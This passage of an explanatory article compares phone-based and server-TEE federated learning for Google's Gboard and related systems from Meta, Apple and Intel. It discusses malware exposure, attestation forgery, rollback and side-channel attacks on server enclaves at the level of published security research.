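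Google made these measurements of its own product. They show that the system works at scale, but Google has used it only for models with up to 10 million weights, so they don't yet show that it overcomes the limit on model size. The language model that Geyko and colleagues adapted on an iPhone was about 300 times larger. Daly and colleagues say that training much larger models efficiently may require GPUs inside the protected environment.

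### What malware on the phone could still read

Daly and colleagues treat the operator of the server program as the untrusted party, and their privacy comparison does not consider malware on a phone. Eichner and colleagues, who describe the underlying design, list data scientists, policy authors, software authors, platform and data center operators, and other users as possible adversaries, but not software spying on the phone's owner. The move's effect on an infected phone therefore has to be inferred from how the system works.

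| Data in the phone's memory | Training on the phone | Uploading examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stored examples | Exposed to malware that can open the example store | The same |
| Examples in use | Unencrypted throughout training | Unencrypted while the phone selects and encrypts them |
| Weights during training | A new version of the shared model in each round | None |
| Activations, error signals and gradients | Present for every batch | None |
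| Model update | Present until sent | None |

Once training moves to protected servers, malware on the phone can no longer read gradients and reconstruct examples from them. The benefit to the phone's owner is limited, because the phone still handles the examples unencrypted, and they are more valuable than the gradients. A compromised operating system can also still copy text as the user types it.

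The period of exposure is shorter, however. In the Japanese test, the earlier system needed 19.5 million contributions from 8.5 million phones, so each phone trained about 2.3 times on average. With the new system, each phone prepares one upload. An app could delete its examples as soon as it has uploaded them, whereas the earlier system could train on the same records repeatedly. Eichner and colleagues note that in some cases a device need not save the data at all. It is unclear whether Gboard deletes examples after uploading them or ever avoids saving them.

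Other participants probably gain more. An attacker who controlled a phone in the earlier system could watch the shared model change from round to round, which helps with membership and property inference. Phones in the new system receive only the finished model, which they need to make suggestions. Malware could still copy that model, but the noise added during training limits what an attacker could learn from it about any one phone's data.

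The academic prototypes keep training on the phone and run it in a TEE there. Eichner and colleagues at Google decided against relying on TEEs in client devices because they were not widely available, and because the code had to fit into existing apps that other companies may have built.

### Systems that still compute on the device

Meta's federated learning system, Papaya, computes gradients on phones, according to Daly and colleagues. Each phone trains independently and uploads its result, and an Intel SGX enclave on the server helps combine the results without exposing any one of them. This design removes the delays of waiting for a whole group of phones, one of the problems Google wanted to solve. But the training examples, weights and gradients still pass through the phone's memory, so Papaya adds no protection against malware that reads them there.

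Meta also uses the Papaya name for a system that collects statistics. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes how phones in this system check an SGX enclave's attestation before sending it encrypted data, much as phones in Google's system check the key service.

Apple built a system that trains on consumer devices and has contributed to models for Siri's speech recognition and the iPhone keyboard. Eichner and colleagues say it uses new encryption keys for each round, adds up the results in the server's memory and applies differential privacy. Apple had not published the device or server code. As with Papaya, the device still computes the update in its own memory.

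The available descriptions of training at the two companies are several years old. Daly and colleagues cite a 2022 paper for Papaya and a 2021 paper for Apple. There appears to be no public report from 2025 or 2026 on how much either company still trains on phones. Both now run inference for some AI requests in protected environments on their servers, but this does not show that they have moved training there.

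Intel's OpenFL can protect clients more directly by running training inside SGX enclaves on their own machines. The enclaves are meant to keep the model secret and let the server check which code produced an update. A hospital that trains this way might protect its gradients from malware on the same machine, and also its scans if they enter the enclave encrypted.

### What the server hardware has to withstand

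Google's new system makes the server a much more valuable target. In the earlier system, an attacker who broke through the server's protections would have obtained model updates and would have had to reconstruct the text from them. Now the attacker could obtain the text itself, potentially from millions of people. Malware on a person's phone exposes only that owner's data, unless it spreads widely.

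Eichner and colleagues argue that the data stay private as long as either the chip maker's protections hold or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. An outside criminal would therefore have to both break into Google's systems and defeat the TEE. A malicious operator already has access to those systems and would have to defeat only the TEE. The 2024 design excluded physical attacks on the grounds that they require great sophistication, but researchers have since used equipment costing less than $1,000 to carry out such attacks on servers.

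Attestation is a particular weak point because phones check only the key service and rely on it to check everything else. If an attacker could forge the key service's attestation, phones might encrypt their examples for the attacker. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software attack that extracted an attestation secret from older AMD processors, so such forgery is a realistic concern.

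Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a related flaw in a similar service, Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages in server TEEs. Phones could not tell a new attestation report from an old one, so an attacker who broke into the TEE once could have reused a stolen report indefinitely to run a fake server. Meta has since addressed the problem. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that NCC Group, a security company, assessed Google's comparable service and found a timing flaw that could identify users under certain conditions, which Google considered low risk. There appears to be no similar public audit of Google's training system.

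#### Restarting the server

A malicious operator might also try to restart a TEE from an earlier saved state. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed how this could undermine several published designs for protected federated servers. The operator could repeat a round without one client and compare the two results to isolate that client's update. Google's key service is designed to prevent this. It keeps its records only in the memory of several TEEs, together with the decryption keys, so wiping the records would also destroy the keys.

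In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) note that copying records between several TEEs requires a lot of trusted code, which is hard to verify. Other researchers have found flaws in some systems of this kind. Takagi and Hasegawa propose that randomly chosen phones check the server's records in each round instead. A forged record would then have about a 1 in 100 million chance of passing, but phones would again have to take part throughout training, which Google's system avoids.

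#### Watching the protected program

The operator of a server cannot read a TEE's memory but can observe which parts of it a program uses. Such a side channel can leak data without breaking the encryption. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this reveals on servers with AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the two TEE technologies that Google's training system uses.

One test targeted the code Gboard uses to discover new words that many people type, using website names instead of words. The program processed the same name ten times in one run, and nine times followed by a different name in the other. The two runs left visibly different patterns of memory use, because a new name makes the program do extra work.

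They then built a simplified version of the program and played a malicious operator who submits 99 fake entries alongside one real one. A simple classifier could always tell which of two websites the real user had submitted. In a harder test with 1,000 websites, the researchers could always tell whether the user's site belonged to a group that might reveal their language or location. When it did, the attack's accuracy at identifying the exact site was 44% of the way from the best informed guess to certainty.

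Adding a random number of fake entries, around 200 on average at a strong privacy setting, hid the leak in the final stage of the program, but the earlier counting stage still leaked. The attack also had advantages that a real one might lack, since the researchers assumed the operator knew exactly how common each website was.

SNPeek did not test the training program, so its success rates do not carry over. Training repeats much the same matrix multiplications whatever the data, so it may leak less than counting words does. But it runs on the same kind of hardware, and chip makers leave software developers to deal with most side channels. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with SNPeek, studied similar leaks in Intel's TDX, the other technology Google uses. Six of SNPeek's seven researchers had Google affiliations, so the study is not an independent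 check, although its findings are unfavorable to Google's software.

In a different Google project, Zhang and colleagues also tested a program written to leak data on purpose. It sent data out of the TEE at 497 kilobits per second without errors. This matters for training because Google lets the developers of a training task keep private the code that prepares each user's data. Outsiders can check the rules that limit what this code releases, but not the code itself. Daly and colleagues list side channels as a known limitation of this option.

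Google acknowledges limits to this protection. Cheu and colleagues wrote that their system, which shares its key service with the training system, did not yet protect against side channels. Slides from a 2026 Google talk, published by USENIX, claim that TEEs keep data confidential but add the footnote "With known attacks on current hardware".

Google has added a second layer of protection for the statistics it collects from phones. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding new side channels in trusted execution environments (TEEs). Their system therefore combines a TEE with a new form of secure aggregation, in which each phone sends a single encrypted message and the server can decrypt only the total. Even someone who broke into the TEE would not find any one person's data there.

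This layer works because the server only has to add numbers, whereas computing a gradient there requires the examples themselves. Gascón and Raykova are exploring which other calculations their method could support, but for now, using it to protect training would mean computing each update on the phone, which would put the gradients back in the phone's memory.
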